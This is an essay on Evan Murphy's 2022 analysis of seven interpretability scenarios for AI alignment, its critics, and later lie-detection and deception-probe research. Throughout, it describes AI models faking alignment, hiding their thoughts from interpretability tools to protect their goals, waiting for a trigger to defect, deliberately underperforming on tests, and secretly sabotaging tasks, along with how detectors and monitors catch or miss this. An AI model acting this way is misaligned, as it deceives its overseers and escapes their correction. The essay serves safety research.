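# Evan R. Murphy's seven scenarios for interpretability: how the 2022 analysis was received and how it held up

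## What the 2022 post argued and what response it drew

Interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. A neural network learns from data instead of following steps a programmer wrote, so its developers can see every number inside it and still not know how it reaches an answer or what it is aiming at. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long hoped that interpretability could reveal both. Older writing often calls the field "transparency".

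On 12 May 2022 Evan R. Murphy published "Interpretability's Alignment-Solving Potential: Analysis of 7 Scenarios" on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appears, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Murphy had worked for 11 years as a software engineer at Google and start-ups before turning to AI safety, and the post grew out of his final project for an introductory AI safety course. He imagined seven breakthroughs in interpretability and assessed how much each would help solve alignment.

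### The question and the four parts of alignment

In February 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked which well-scoped research activities were most likely to be useful for alignment, with the long-run future in mind. He wanted work that addressed the hardest and most important parts of the problem and that newcomers could contribute to without first adopting an unusual worldview. He thought such work could absorb a great deal of money and talent. Murphy (2022) proposed interpretability as one answer in *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century*, the series that includes the seven scenarios.

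Murphy's seven-scenarios post is only about whether interpretability could help with the hardest parts of alignment. Its optimism comes partly from its method. Murphy followed Karnofsky's advice to imagine the best case for each line of research, in order to learn which would be most valuable if it went well. He covered fewer theories of impact than the 20 in Neel Nanda's list, but discussed each at greater length.

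Murphy divided the problem into four parts, following Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who in 2020 had surveyed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Outer alignment is whether the objective that developers train a model on is one we would want it to pursue. Inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford to use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

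Few proposals do well on all four. Under "microscope AI", people study a trained model's internals to learn what it has learned, and never let it act. That looks fairly safe, but a rival whose AI does act may well win the market. Reinforcement learning on a hand-written objective looks less safe but may well be more competitive. Murphy took inner alignment to be the hardest part, because none of Hubinger's 11 proposals could confidently secure it with the technology of the time. He worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects to pursue a different goal later. Good behaviour is no evidence against deceptive alignment, so the case for examining a model's internals is strongest here.

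### The seven scenarios

Murphy ordered the scenarios roughly from most aspirational to most attainable, though he admitted that the ranking was often a guess. In the list below, a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the training objective. Myopia means optimizing only for the present training step or episode.

| | Capability | What Murphy hoped it would allow | A weak point he named |
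|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full understanding of any neural network | Finding deceptive alignment and most other inner failures by inspection | Tools may not carry over between architectures |
| 2 | Detecting mesa-optimizers and reading off their goals | Comparing a model's goal with the training objective | A model may run on loose heuristics instead of a goal |
| 3 | Reliable lie detection | Asking a model about its goals and trusting the answer | The model can decline to answer |
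| 4 | Verifying myopia | Largely ruling out deceptive alignment | Myopic systems may not be competitive |
| 5 | Locating a model's beliefs about its observations | Searching for anything it could see that would make it defect | The search may be too narrow or too broad |
| 6 | Detecting human modelling | Keeping a scientific AI ignorant of people, and so worse at manipulating them | Knowledge of people may be inseparable from knowledge of the world |
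| 7 | Identifying beliefs about training versus deployment | Deploying a model only where it cannot tell the two apart | The model may defect at random |

Murphy took three possible standards for fully understanding a neural network from Chris Olah, a pioneer of reverse-engineering such networks. The first is to have a theory of what every neuron does and prove it layer by layer, taking the theories for one layer as given and showing that the weights produce the behavior theorized for the next. The second is to have a theory that explains every individual weight. In one vision model, for example, the connection from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only at the bottom of the image, where cars have wheels. The third is to rebuild the network with handwritten weights, without consulting the original.

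Lie detection would need much less. Murphy imagined researchers studying many small models in situations that reward lying, until they found a "neural tell", a pattern of activity that is always present when a model lies. He argued that such a detector could also test for myopia. Suppose two copies of a model debate before a judge, both under the detector, and the judge asks what the first copy ultimately wants. If the copies are myopic, caring only about winning the present debate, the first does best to admit that, and the second, unable to lie unnoticed, concedes. If they also care about later debates, the first has a reason to keep quiet, and either the second exposes it or both refuse to answer. Since neither outcome looks like the myopic one, the judge could tell the two cases apart. If both refused, developers would still have an honest model whose long-term goal they did not know,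 and Murphy said he would probably retrain it.

Another danger is that a deceptive model might wait to misbehave until it sees a sign that testers cannot fake. The usual example is the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that factoring it for use in training would probably take too much computation. With good enough tools for locating a model's beliefs about its observations, testers could find the part of the network that represents having seen the factors and check what the model would do if it held that belief. Hubinger calls this approach, which searches over beliefs instead of inputs, relaxed adversarial training.

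The scenario about training and deployment addresses the same waiting model by preventing it from telling whether it has been deployed. Developers could restrict the model to environments that match its beliefs about training, which would limit its usefulness, or they could train its beliefs about training and deployment to match, which would make training more expensive.

### Eleven proposals out of eleven

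Murphy wrote that interpretability "cannot be a complete alignment solution in isolation" and must always accompany some other proposal or design. He had once treated it as secondary for that reason, but he changed his mind after finding one approach after another stuck on a problem that interpretability could solve. His best example was Hubinger's survey, in which all 11 proposals rely on transparency tools.

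According to a footnote, three of the proposals have "transparency tools" in their names, and five more use relaxed adversarial training. Hubinger had argued in 2019 that such training could hardly give meaningful guarantees without a way to see inside the model. Microscope AI consists entirely of interpretability. STEM AI, a system confined to scientific and mathematical problems, needs transparency tools for its inner alignment. The remaining proposal relies on overseers who inspect the model at intervals, and Hubinger specified that they would use transparency tools.

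The tally is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Hubinger wrote the survey, supplied the four criteria, and made the argument that ties relaxed adversarial training to transparency, so the result is closer to one researcher's considered view than to eleven separate findings. It also shows only that every plan needs interpretability tools, not that anyone can build them.

Murphy credited most of the scenarios with helping outer alignment, but usually indirectly, by making another technique safe to use. He relied most on imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model. In the limit this amounts to an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, and Murphy followed Hubinger in thinking it very likely to be outer aligned. Readers who doubt that have reason to give less weight to his outer-alignment claims, though his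 inner-alignment claims do not depend on it.

### Murphy's own reasons for doubt

Murphy gave reasons for hope about interpretability. Researchers can see every weight of an artificial network and feed it any input they like, advantages that neuroscientists never had. Researchers had also already reverse-engineered large parts of early vision models, and had located and edited individual facts inside language models. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agree on little else about alignment, both thought the work worth doing, although Yudkowsky expected its results to come far too late.

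His list of obstacles is longer and begins with reliability. A lie detector that is right 99% of the time would be an impressive achievement, but the remaining 1% might still be too great a risk with an advanced system that might try to deceive people. Another obstacle is active concealment. An AI trying to preserve its goals has a reason to scramble its internal activity, since someone with interpretability tools might decide to change those goals. Murphy thought even a friendly AI might do this. He gave the example of a model that thinks a random thought every 200 to 500 milliseconds to confuse anyone watching. Inspecting models early in training might help, as might rewarding them for being readable, though a model could learn to game the measure of readability.

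Other obstacles would arise even without scheming. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved in 2022 that an attacker can give certain kinds of network a backdoor that no efficient method will detect. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, and forcing each neuron to represent one thing might make the network uncompetitive. Advanced AI might use concepts alien to humans. New models are often released with architectures that interpretability researchers have not yet studied. Murphy also conceded that better interpretability might speed up progress in AI capabilities, but he agreed with Olah that it would probably help safety more.

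Nearly all the scenarios failed to address suboptimality alignment, an inner alignment failure in which a model behaves well only because of a mistake or a gap in its knowledge, and turns dangerous once it learns better. Correctly reading the model's present goal may not show what that goal will become. Murphy said he had no good answer to this problem or to the cost that interpretability can add to training. He concluded that interpretability was probably the best resource for inner alignment, but that the most promising scenarios needed near-perfect versions of techniques that researchers had "barely begun to develop".

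### The response

Readers upvoted the post but left no comments. In April 2026, Murphy's author page showed 58 points for the seven scenarios and 16 for the introduction to the series, with no comments on either. The Alignment Forum, which keeps its own score, showed 23 and 4 points for the two posts in March 2026, also without comments. Murphy (2022) announced the work on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day in *New series of posts answering one of Holden's "Important, actionable research questions"*, which received 9 points and no comments.

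Some of his other posts drew more discussion. The same author page lists ten posts from 2022, six of which drew comments, including 19 for a December experiment on myopia in language models, 15 for a link to a paper on self-improving models, 12 for a note on a US Senate bill, and four for a short question about what "step" and "episode" mean in machine learning. The seven scenarios post has the highest score of the ten. Its length may have discouraged comments, since most of the posts that drew them take one to three minutes to read, although the myopia experiment takes ten.

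The lack of objections is weak evidence of anything, since readers may have had objections they didn't post. The score is also hard to interpret. LessWrong weights votes by the voter's standing, so 58 points may represent far fewer than 58 people, and readers may upvote a post because they find it a useful survey or because they agree with it. Murphy expected disagreement about particular claims and said he looked forward to learning from it.

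Some of the disagreement had already taken place while Murphy was drafting the post. Joe Collman checked his first attempt at dividing up the alignment problem and broadly agreed with it, but questioned the argument about debate. He suggested that an advanced AI asked for its ultimate goal might describe a messy set of heuristics that happens to correlate with winning, or reply that the question is confused. Murphy thought follow-up questions could deal with this. Donald Hobson disputed the premise that a myopic model cannot be deceptive. He argued that a myopic model that believed in time travel might behave well until deployment, then seize power, build a time machine and go back to set its reward in the current episode to infinity. The example shows that a short planning horizon protects people only if the model's beliefs about cause and effect are roughly normal. Conversations with Nick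 Turner led to a section on "Scenario X", the possibility that basic research into neural networks yields a route to alignment that nobody has foreseen.

The record after publication consists mainly of Murphy's own comments. Three entries in *All of Evan R. Murphy's Comments + Replies* refer to the post or its ideas. One recommends the series as a companion to another writer's section on transparency. Another is in the discussion of Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which proposes getting alignment research out of models that predict text instead of pursuing goals. Jose wanted a test that would reject models that plan ahead, and Murphy suggested using interpretability to verify myopia. Murphy also admitted that his analysis had left out such predictive models, and that for them it might be enough to detect a mesa-optimizer without reading its goal. Jose agreed almost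 entirely, but asked how detection would work mechanically and worried about whether it would work in time.

The third comment, which recommends the scenario on reading off goals, is almost certainly a response to John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth started from the same pattern that Murphy had counted in Hubinger's survey, that elaborate proposals all work better with great interpretability tools. But he went further and argued that developers with tools that good could skip the proposals. They would find the model's internal search process and its internal concept of what its users intend, then point the search process at that concept. He argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem but, like Murphy, accepted that it would leave the choice of target unsolved.

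This much shorter post started a debate, which Murphy's had not. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems that matter would contain a general search process. He told Murphy that expecting one was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that search is inefficient compared with learned rules of thumb, because no model limited to 10^15 operations can compare 10^100 plans. Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to be brute force, and that a capable system would generate its own shortcuts for whatever goal it had. Shah came to accept that such a design was plausible but still expected search to play a minor role. In September 2023 LessWrong republished the exchange under the names of all three men, and it received 88 points. Shah's doubt applies directly to Murphy's second scenario, since a detector for mesa-optimizers is of little use if dangerous systems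 turn out not to be mesa-optimizers, a possibility Murphy had listed himself.

Murphy promised at least one more post in the series, on whether newcomers could readily contribute to interpretability, and was considering another that would put probabilities on the scenarios. He had held the probabilities back partly because he expected to revise the list in response to readers' comments. Neither post appears in his list of publications, and *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century* still had only two posts in May 2026. By early 2025 Murphy was working on AI governance at the University of California, Berkeley.

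### Three tests

Murphy's post gives no probabilities, so it cannot be scored as a forecast, but it is specific enough to check in other ways. One test is whether anyone has built the capabilities in its table. These include lie detection that works every time and the ability to read a model's goals precisely, so a tool that usually works on selected models does not qualify.

Another question is whether the obstacles Murphy predicted turned up. Researchers can observe concealment, neurons with several meanings, and interpretability research lagging behind new architectures.

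The last test comes from Nathan Helm-Burger's question to Murphy about whether partial success would help, which Murphy left open. Murphy's remarks point both ways. A detector that misses one lie in a hundred may be unsafe to rely on, yet one that catches some models lying would give developers and governments a reason to coordinate. Much depends on the kind of error. Collman observed that false alarms in the search for defection are tolerable if they do not make the whole procedure uncompetitive. The harm from a missed deception has no such limit.

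## The debate over how much interpretability can do for alignment

### Nanda's list and the trouble with audits

Earlier in 2022, Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had collected the arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would reduce risk from AI. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) gave 20 of them in a few lines each. Nanda called them scattered, early-stage thoughts and invited readers to score each one out of ten.

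A small discussion group that Nanda ran gave its highest rating to the argument that interpretability speeds up other alignment research by letting researchers see why a model gives a bad answer. Auditing a model for deception came second, and helping rival developers trust one another came last. Murphy cited Nanda's survey, in which eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows but does not say) scored 4.0. Finding evidence for or against threat models, such as a real example of a danger that researchers had only theorized about, scored 7.1. These scores mostly reflect a few people's hunches. Only three people had voted on eliciting latent knowledge, and Murphy thought they had probably pictured the field continuing at its current pace, without the extra money and talent he was assuming.

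If one of the 20 arguments in Nanda's list fails, the other 19 remain. Nanda later defended the list on that ground, saying he would rather keep many theories in mind than reason backwards from one fragile story. But each entry is only a few lines long, which is too short to show which step is likely to fail. The entry on auditing for deception, for example, says that looking at random parts of a model might be enough. Murphy's lie-detection scenario depends on a neural sign of lying that carries over from small models to large ones, and on a model that has coherent beliefs and will answer questions. These specific assumptions make the scenario easier to criticize and to check.

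The most useful objection in the comments on Nanda's list came from Rohin Shah, who doubted that audits of finished models had "a great story for wins". He argued that a safe model would have been safe without the audit, and that if an audit found a model dangerous, its developer would hold it back and a less careful developer would release something similar. Charlie Steiner added that a failed audit helps only developers who understand what went wrong, because training again does not give an independent chance of a safe model. Another commenter replied that one lab might have enough of a lead to try again, or might persuade the others that a certain design kept producing unsafe models. Shah agreed that this was possible. A year later he wrote that he had understated the value of audits, since a developer known to audit its models deeply may alarm its rivals less and give them less reason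 to race.

The objection applies to Murphy's first three scenarios whenever developers use the tools as a final check. Murphy anticipated part of it, warning that a team able to read a model's goals might keep training and discarding models without ever producing one that passed. But he counted this as a training cost, and he had set aside the coordination problem of a rival releasing its model anyway.

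Shah preferred to use interpretability tools during training, where they might stop deception from developing. Nanda suspected that training against a tool would make it stop working. He was more hopeful about audits, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside. He compared the model to a person who knows that aliens are reading their mind but has no idea how to hide a deceptive thought. One reader replied that the comparison was backwards, because people overseeing a very capable AI would be more like five-year-olds trying to read an adult's mind. Murphy's sixth scenario and one version of his seventh depend on training against a detector. Murphy had admitted that models might learn to game a measure of readability, but he did not apply that concern to either scenario.

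### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), published five weeks after Murphy's post, set out the order in which he expected interpretability to advance. He separated best-case questions, which concern a part of the model that researchers choose ("what does this component do?"), from worst-case questions, which concern the whole model ("does anything in here do this?"). Finding a hidden goal requires answering a worst-case question, as do nearly all of Murphy's scenarios, because a detector that has examined only half the network cannot rule out a problem in the other half.

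| Level | What researchers could do | Where it meets Murphy's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of a model's important parts, one at a time | Groundwork for all seven |
| 2 | Explain why training produced those parts | Groundwork for checks during training |
| 3 | Train on a tool's verdict about one part without spoiling the tool | Groundwork for training against a detector |
| 4 | Tell whether a structure exists anywhere in a model that is not hiding it | Detecting mesa-optimizers, if the model is not deceptive |
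| 5 | Explain why training produced that structure | Seeing a bad goal develop |
| 6 | Reliably train such structures in or out, if the model never becomes deceptive | Verifying and enforcing myopia |
| 7 | Answer worst-case questions about a model that is trying to evade the tools | Catching deception directly |
| 8 | Train the deception away | Repairing a deceptive model |

Only the top two levels of Hubinger's tree help find or remove deception that already exists, and critics often cite the tree as showing that only those levels help against deception. But at level 6, developers could look for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and train it out before any deception begins. Hubinger placed his tipping point, where solving alignment starts to look within reach, at this level. This approach is close to Murphy's fourth scenario, and it makes that scenario look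 more attainable than the ones that require catching a deceiver. Hubinger cautioned that it works only if deception really requires the precursor, a condition that Donald Hobson's time-travelling AI also illustrates. He noted that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

Levels 4 and 5 work only on models that are not deceptive, and developers at those levels could not tell whether their model was deceptive.

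Hubinger was also much less hopeful than Murphy about lie detection. Murphy had taken progress in brain-scan lie detectors for humans as a sign that a detector for AI was possible, since artificial networks are far easier to study than brains. Hubinger guessed that people could learn to beat any lie detector that current neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. He agreed that networks are easier to inspect, but thought models might also have more control over their own thinking than people do. A model could beat a detector without knowing how its thoughts are encoded, by resolving to behave well until something very strange happened and then reconsidering.

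### The case against almost every theory

The broadest attack came in August 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). Charbel-Raphaël taught interpretability to newcomers and thought he had steered too many of them into it. He went through nearly all of Nanda's list and argued that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He said he had erred on the side of claiming too much so that readers would argue with specific points.

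He began with auditing for deception. He judged that the field had reached only the second of Hubinger's levels. Researchers had worked out how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, decides which of two people a sentence refers to, but he could not see how accumulating such results would produce a test for deception. He thought that if a lab discovered a deceptive model, it would most likely do so by prompting it. He also used an argument of Hubinger's against the field. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle. The model might still seize power when the chance came, but until then an inspector would find no deceptive thought.

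Murphy had conceded that models might hide their thoughts, but he had not conceded that a model might have no deceptive thoughts to hide. One of the extra scenarios he suggested for later study assumes that a deceptive model must use computation to look for ways to defect, and that inspectors could spot this. His fifth scenario is less vulnerable to the objection because it tests what the model would do if it believed it had a chance to defect. Hubinger replied that Charbel-Raphaël's critique quoted him on how hard it is to catch deception with interpretability but left out his view that catching it with other methods would be even harder. Charbel-Raphaël wanted overseers to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Hubinger doubted that a model would have to write its deception down legibly.

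Charbel-Raphaël was most confident in his case against "enumerative safety", the plan of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as a wheel. He argued that features are neither safe nor dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognize a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking come from many parts working together. Networks also spread features across overlapping sets of neurons, which is called superposition, so inspectors would have too many combinations to check.

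This argument most damages Murphy's first scenario, especially the standard that defines full understanding as a neuron-by-neuron explanation of the network. Murphy had listed superposition as an obstacle, but not the possibility that a network could be dangerous even if each of its parts looked harmless. For his seventh scenario, Murphy had hoped that training a model so that its beliefs about training and deployment match might not reduce its performance. But Charbel-Raphaël observed that a model's awareness of its situation probably includes the date, its location and what its users need, and that removing such knowledge would make it less useful.

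Charbel-Raphaël argued that reverse engineering would either explain too little or make models dangerously easy to improve. In one study of a two-layer network, researchers revised their explanation of a simple behaviour four times and could still account for only 86% of the model's performance on their measure. He reasoned that anyone able to rewrite GPT-4 as readable code could also improve that code, perhaps automatically. This second concern applies to rebuilding a network by hand, another of Murphy's standards for full understanding. Murphy knew that interpretability could speed up AI capabilities, but in his first scenario he counted finding and fixing a network's inefficiencies as a benefit, because it would make the safer system more competitive. Charbel-Raphaël feared that developers would use such insights for capabilities first, since progress there is easier to measure.

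Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, suggested a standard in the comments for how complete a reverse-engineered explanation would have to be. Researchers would pick parts of a model at random and explain each well enough to account for 90% of the optimization that training had put into it. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated, the full explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought one of the field's best-known results, on the parts of a vision model that detect curves, probably met less than a tenth of this standard. Greenblatt saw a clearer use for methods that start from a model's high-level behaviour without trying to explain every part. Murphy's second and third scenarios could in principle use such methods, which is a reason to judge those scenarios separately from the first.

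Charbel-Raphaël viewed two of the proposals more favourably. He thought retargeting the search, John Wentworth's plan to find a model's goal and replace it, was promising because researchers would need to understand only the part that drives the model. A study of a maze-solving network had encouraged him, but he doubted that steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, would work reliably against deception. His assessment bears on Murphy's second scenario, which, like retargeting the search, requires someone to find the model's goal first.

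Relaxed adversarial training, the subject of Murphy's fifth scenario, was part of the only approach that Charbel-Raphaël said excited him. But he thought it left too many settings to choose, and that developers could not safely adjust them by trial and error on a powerful deceptive model. A network that holds up under small changes to its internal activity may still turn deceptive under larger ones. He cited a related method that caught about 90% of planted backdoors; Murphy had already said that even 99% might be too risky for a lie detector. When he wrote, Charbel-Raphaël knew of nobody who had tested latent adversarial training, the specific version he had in mind.

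Charbel-Raphaël's last argument was that even complete success in interpretability would leave people in danger. He compared it to atomic bombs, which physicists fully understand but which are still dangerous. Murphy had largely conceded this by insisting that interpretability must accompany some other plan and by leaving misuse and coordination out of his analysis. But Murphy wanted more people to work on interpretability, while Charbel-Raphaël wanted newcomers to work on governance and on preventing deception from arising.

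### The replies, and a partial retreat

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected that the critique was wrong to demand a theory of impact from basic science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. Charbel-Raphaël replied that this reasoning would justify any research. Murphy had made a similar argument in his section on "Scenario X", the unforeseen breakthrough. This argument is a good reason to fund some interpretability research, but it doesn't support any of the seven scenarios in particular, because Murphy worked backwards to them from the results he wanted.

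Shah saw interpretability as a way to give other safety methods new abilities. If a tool could show which topics a model was considering, two AIs in a debate could criticize each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. This resembles Murphy's debate under a lie detector, but the tool would not have to be perfect. Shah admitted that it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. He also pointed out that two of the main complaints about interpretability research, that it helps capabilities and that models may learn to fool the tools, apply to almost any attempt to build an aligned model. Charbel-Raphaël agreed that his deeper concern was the share of funding that went to alignment instead of governance.

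In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he now considered the agenda more feasible. His two main reasons were sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features meant to be readable, and methods that find and steer broad concepts inside a model. He still saw big problems with sparse autoencoders, and he stood by his view of what the field should prioritize. He mostly changed his mind about what the tools can do, which does not answer his argument that a list of features cannot show whether a model is safe.

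### Nanda's change of mind and the pragmatic turn

By 2025 Nanda was running Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had become somewhat more sceptical. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agreed that judging a model only by its behaviour has deep flaws, but argued that interpretability has equally deep ones. He wrote that superposition and errors in the best available tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if models could not deliberately hide their thoughts. He still wanted interpretability to be one of several safeguards.

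This is close to Murphy's conclusion that the best scenarios needed near-perfect tools. Murphy had left open whether less capable tools would be enough, and Nanda thought they would. According to Rob Wiblin's interview with him, recorded in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and instead hoped to pick up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Such a tool could not certify a model as Murphy's lie detector was meant to, but it could make deception harder to get away with.

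In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety goal and can be tested on today's models. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and to develop new ones only when those fail. It still leaves room for curiosity-driven work, within a time limit and with a proxy task to check the result. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The DeepMind team had in effect stopped pursuing Murphy's first scenario,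 while his seventh, on beliefs about training and deployment, had become a practical research topic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more urgent case earlier in 2025. He argued that people would have to see inside models much more clearly to deal with deception and power-seeking. Nobody had yet found solid evidence of either in real-world conditions, he wrote, partly because nobody could catch a model thinking such thoughts, and without that evidence it was hard to rally support for action. Murphy had made the same point about an imperfect lie detector. Charbel-Raphaël answered this kind of argument by saying that interpretability is not the only way to show that a model is deceptive. Amodei's argument also has the same gap as Murphy's count of Hubinger's 11 proposals, because needing a tool does not make it possible to build.

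In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, defended the search for deeper theories. He compared AI developers who see no need for such theories to structural engineers who think they can do without models of wind shear. He accepted that people may reasonably doubt a particular theory while it is new and untested. Like the pragmatists, he urged researchers to work on problems that matter instead of toy examples.

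Critics of the pragmatic turn think it will crowd out research aimed at understanding models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then have to compete with methods that skip this step. It says the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The post gives the example of tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Users cannot trace which part of the activity produced the explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* repeated Ngo's objection from 2023, adding that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

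The dispute matters more for some of Murphy's scenarios than for others. The pragmatic approach suits lie detection well because researchers can compare a lie detector with simple questioning on today's models. Work toward fully understanding a network may show no comparable benefit until most of it is done, so a team that drops whatever fails to beat a simpler method would probably abandon that work early.

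## Did tools arrive that read a model's workings, goals and lies?

### What Murphy wanted from a lie detector

In Murphy's third scenario, a lie detector for AI is always right. He guessed that a model describing what it knows would draw on the part of the network that holds facts about the world, while a lying model might also use the circuitry it needs for imagining untrue things when writing fiction. He expected some pattern to accompany every lie, but did not expect it to match this guess.

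Murphy then wanted developers to train a model until it always passed the detector. They could ask this model about its goals or, if it could not describe them, about what it would do in hypothetical situations. They would have to question it carefully, because a true answer can still mislead. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that training against a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, so developers would also need to know which of these had happened.

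Murphy hoped for a lot from such a detector, as his debate example shows. In it, a judge asks one of two identical copies of a model what it ultimately wants. The detector would also serve as a test for myopia, and a myopic model would always have a reason to report what it knew.

All of this requires the detector to work on a model's statements about its own goals. These are the hardest to test it on, because researchers cannot look up the right answer as they can for a geography question.

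### Lie detectors since 2022

Murphy pointed to unfinished work by Collin Burns on a "truthfulness direction" in a model's internal activity. In 2023, Burns and colleagues published a method that searches for such a direction without being told which statements are true. The same year, Pacchiardi and colleagues showed in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that a lie detector might not need access to a model's internals. After a suspected lie, they asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and fed the answers to a simple classifier. They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 lying about facts when instructed to, but it also worked on other models, including some fine-tuned to lie.

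Most later detectors are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The best-known come from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who in 2025 gave a model true and false statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold for flagging an answer using individual tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) when it should have used each answer's average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in one of the original tests.

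Murphy expected researchers to look for signs of lying in small models, since training powerful ones to lie would be dangerous. He called it a major assumption that what they found would carry over to advanced models. Deception has turned out to be harder to detect in small models. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues trained probes to recognize deceptive arguments for wrong answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, were right 70–80% of the time on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on reasoning versions of those models. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across 31 models and four kinds of detector. These results are encouraging, but they don't test Murphy's assumption, because the researchers trained each probe on the same model it would monitor.

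It is also unclear whether the examples in these tests are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that researchers lack the clear examples they need to test detectors. A stick insect deceives predators without intending anything, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be closer to the insect. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. If a detector doesn't flag such answers as lies, it may have failed or it may be correct.

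This ambiguity affects one of the most discouraging results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of them made to underperform on tests of their abilities. A second team, using deception probes and methods that need no access to internals, classified one of the five correctly, and two once it could also fine-tune the models. But the researchers doubted that the underperforming models saw themselves as holding back, in which case the probes had no deception to detect.

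Cooney and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity. They surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own. Each reasons about its secret in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. One type, for example, believes the user is a woman and uses feminine word endings when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

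| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | Activity while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activity as the model replies to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's leaning towards yes or no on 50 questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose chain of thought revealed their secret. Cooney and colleagues concluded that detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as one of several auditing tools. Nanda gave interpretability roughly the same role in 2025.

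### The strongest results so far

The outlook for probes improved considerably in October 2026. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had good reason to think false. They trained larger probes that read many layers and tokens at once. Almost all the training examples were falsehoods that anyone could spot from the transcript, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it had just used. They wanted to know whether probes trained on these would also catch lies that a reader could not spot from the transcript.

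They first tested for sabotage using SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a second task on instruction. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe had a 98.7% chance of scoring a random sabotaging step above a random honest one, against 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. There, one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than the comparison monitor did, at a fraction of the cost.

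Their tests on hidden goals come closest to Murphy's debate. Eight models had each been given a secret goal and trained to deny it, and the researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. On five of the eight, the probes ranked lies above honest denials 90.4% to 99.7% of the time. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues' project, in which probes had done badly. In another test, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. No one could have told from the text which model was lying, but a probe separated them almost perfectly.

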